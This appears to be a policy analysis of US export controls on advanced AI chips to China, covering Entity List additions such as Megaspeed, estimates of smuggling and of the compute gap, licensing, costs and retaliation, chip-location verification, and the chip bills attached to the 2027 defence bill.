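On 23 November BIS added Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to its Entity List. Companies on this list need a licence to receive American goods, and BIS usually refuses to grant one. BIS cited a "significant risk" that the seven would divert chips to unauthorised users, according to Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban*. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Alibaba called the listing of its Singapore subsidiary, Apex Enterprise Solutions, "erroneous" and promised to challenge it, according to *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026).

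American authorities had been investigating Megaspeed since 2024. Nvidia put the company on its own no-sell list in mid-2025, about 17 months before BIS listed it. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, argues that the listing omits the usual extension to foreign-made goods that contain American technology. BIS replies that sending Megaspeed any advanced AI chip is now illegal, wherever the chip was made.

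Even when companies are listed promptly, the restrictions cover only the companies named, and smugglers can set up new ones. A 2025 rule would have automatically extended the restrictions to many affiliates of listed companies, but in November of that year, during a trade truce with China, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspended it for a year.

### Has China trained less?

Chinese developers have said they lack chips. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told an interviewer in 2024 that his company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips and had never been money. In its December 2025 technical report on V3.2, DeepSeek attributed gaps in the model's general knowledge to training it with less compute than the leading closed models had. A month later Justin Lin, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said serving customers used most of his team's computing power, while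 OpenAI could devote far more to research.

Companies' statements that chips hold them back fit the outside estimates, though a company might also blame chips for a disappointing model. Grok 4 took about 86 times as much training compute as Kimi K2.5, which came out half a year later. That comparison leaves out the newest Chinese models, and some of the difference reflects the smaller budget of Kimi's developer, Moonshot AI.

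The gap between Chinese and American models doesn't show whether the controls work, because nobody knows how large it would be without them. Opponents of the controls point out that the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, were only about four months behind the closed frontier in early 2026. The controls might account for all of that gap or none of it.

There are other reasons why a small gap between the two sides' best models doesn't show that the controls have failed. Distillation lets a developer with few chips copy some of the abilities of a model that a rival trained with many. The controls also took effect slowly. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on H800 chips, which Nvidia could legally sell to China until October 2023. And comparing the best models ignores how many copies each side can run. A developer with a tenth of its rival's chips might match the rival's model but run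 only a tenth as many agents to search for software flaws.

Supporters can't credit the controls with holding back China's best models by more than the gap between those models and the leading ones, unless China would otherwise have taken the lead. That gap is months rather than years, even if public benchmarks understate it by half.

Critics add that chip scarcity made Chinese developers more efficient. DeepSeek reported that it trained V3 on 2,048 H800s for about 2.8 million chip-hours, which would cost $5.6 million at $2 an hour, and its engineers wrote special software to cope with the chip's slower connections. This is good evidence that the controls redirected some engineering effort, but weaker evidence that they helped China overall, because American developers also benefit from efficiency and could read DeepSeek's published methods. The stronger claim would require evidence that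 Chinese developers improved faster than similar companies with plenty of chips, and no study appears to have shown this.

### Can the controls limit military use?

Preventing military use is the hardest aim to achieve, since many military uses need few chips. The weights of the best open models take up about one terabyte, and a single server with eight H200 chips has 1,128 gigabytes of memory, enough to run such a model. No border control can reliably keep out a few hundred servers, and Huawei's chips could run the model too.

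The government has also approved sales to companies it links to China's armed forces. Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and the carmaker BYD are all on the list of "Chinese military companies" that the Department of Defense (2026) must by law publish each year, and BIS approved sales of 272,000 chips to the four of them. All four mostly serve civilians, so their listing does not prove that they would pass the chips to the army. But if the government believes its list is accurate, it can't claim that these licences served the military aim.

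Export controls could still make it harder for China's armed forces to train their own frontier models or run very large numbers of agents. It is unknown whether the controls have had this effect, because the People's Liberation Army does not publish what it runs.

### Who has more compute?

The evidence is strongest for the American lead in total computing power. By the count cited earlier, about 72% of the AI compute added worldwide since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% in China.

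Domestic production and smuggling have not closed that gap. The head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. Together, the two figures come to fewer chips than the smallest of the five leading American developers had at the end of 2025. Both estimates are old, though, and Huawei could also use its stock of processors from TSMC. Smuggling has also continued. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole* mentions that Nvidia's B300, a much newer chip, was found in a data centre used by China Telecom.

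The controls are only part of the reason for the American lead, because American companies have also spent far more on data centres. Counting chips by location also excludes any that Chinese companies rent in Malaysia or Singapore.

On these figures, the government's licences threatened the lead more than smuggling did. The 880,000 approved chips are more than six times the median estimate for smuggling in 2024 and more than four times Kessler's limit for Huawei. If they had all shipped, they would have given Chinese companies about half as much computing power as OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

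### What the controls cost

Chip companies have lost sales. When the US government restricted Nvidia's H20 chip and AMD's equivalent in April 2025, Nvidia expected to lose $5.5 billion on stock and commitments and AMD about $800 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump lightens chip bans on China*. Nvidia later recorded a smaller charge of $4.5 billion. It still earned $2.4 billion in China from less advanced chips in the three months to October 2026, and ASML expects about 20% of this year's revenue to come from China, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*.

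New rules can also hurt companies in friendly countries. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) warns that the November rule will immediately disrupt Israeli designers of advanced chips that don't already have US approval, because they can't qualify for the easier of its two routes.

China has retaliated against the controls by restricting mineral exports. In December 2024, a day after BIS announced tighter controls on chipmaking equipment and memory, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. The timing clearly links the ban to the controls. China's 2025 restrictions on rare earths are harder to attribute, because they followed new American tariffs, but they did affect the controls. The United States lifted restrictions on chip-design software in return for rare-earth exports, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the H20 restrictions "a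 negotiating chip", as Hawkins reports. The US government also held off blacklisting DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies to avoid tension with Beijing, according to Head Topics' *US adds Megaspeed to trade blacklist over Nvidia AI chip diversion probe*, which relays Reuters.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that the controls have failed because they helped Huawei become his company's main Chinese rival. Losing access to Nvidia's best chips surely gave Chinese customers a reason to try Huawei's. But Beijing had been subsidising its chip industry for years before the 2022 controls. It also discouraged purchases of Nvidia's H20 and blocked the H200 after Washington had agreed to allow their sale, which suggests that it would have promoted Chinese chips anyway. The controls on chipmaking machines make it harder for Huawei's manufacturers to meet demand for its chips. Selling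 chips to China while restricting the machines would do the most to slow its switch to domestic chips, but it would also give up much of America's lead in computing power.

### Locating chips and identifying customers

Timing a chip's replies to a trusted server can help prove where the chip is. The server sends a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if a chip answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, the round trip is at most 2,000 kilometres and the chip is within 1,000 kilometres of the server. A reply from Guangzhou, about 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least 26 milliseconds. A smuggler could delay the reply, but that would only make the chip seem further away than it is.

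A location test fails if someone extracts the chip's key, and a chip that stops responding may be broken rather than smuggled, so inspectors would still have to visit. Nvidia and other companies used to argue that tracking chips was untested and perhaps infeasible, but on 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require smaller cloud companies outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can report a chip's location for government audits. That makes it hard to argue that tracking is infeasible, although software run by a customer is easier to tamper with than a check built into the chip. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* estimates that more ambitious hardware, which counts a chip's operations, would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread.

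Location checks would not have revealed Chinese customers renting chips that really were in Malaysia. Detecting such rentals requires data centres to identify their customers and those customers' owners. BIS expects exporters to keep records of these checks, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). If a data centre refuses to provide this information, the law presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use, as Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains. This is an effective incentive to disclose, since a data centre that hides its customers may be unable to buy more chips.

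A customer can still split its work among several providers or hide its real owner behind a shell company. Nvidia itself required overseas data centres to get at least 51% of their business from non-Chinese companies. That condition was much too loose, because a data centre with 100,000 chips could have rented 49,000 of them to Chinese customers, about 65 times the new threshold.

### The defence bill in December 2026

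Congress may soon write some of these controls into law. Eastland, citing unnamed sources, reports that congressional leaders had agreed by 4 December to attach three chip bills to the annual defence authorisation bill for 2027. The final text was not yet public and neither chamber had voted on it, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

The AI Overwatch Act would block sales to China of chips as advanced as Nvidia's Blackwell generation and restrict remote access to advanced chips. Eastland says the sales ban would last at least 18 months, but Lau and colleagues describe an updated version as permanent. Blackwell is a generation ahead of the H200, so under the act as Eastland describes it, the administration could keep licensing H200s.

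The Chip Security Act would make the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. The Match Act would further restrict sales of chipmaking tools by companies such as ASML and Tokyo Electron. American officials would first negotiate with allies and then impose the controls on foreign companies directly. An earlier version would have stopped these companies from servicing certain machines already in China, but the current one would require them to get American permission.
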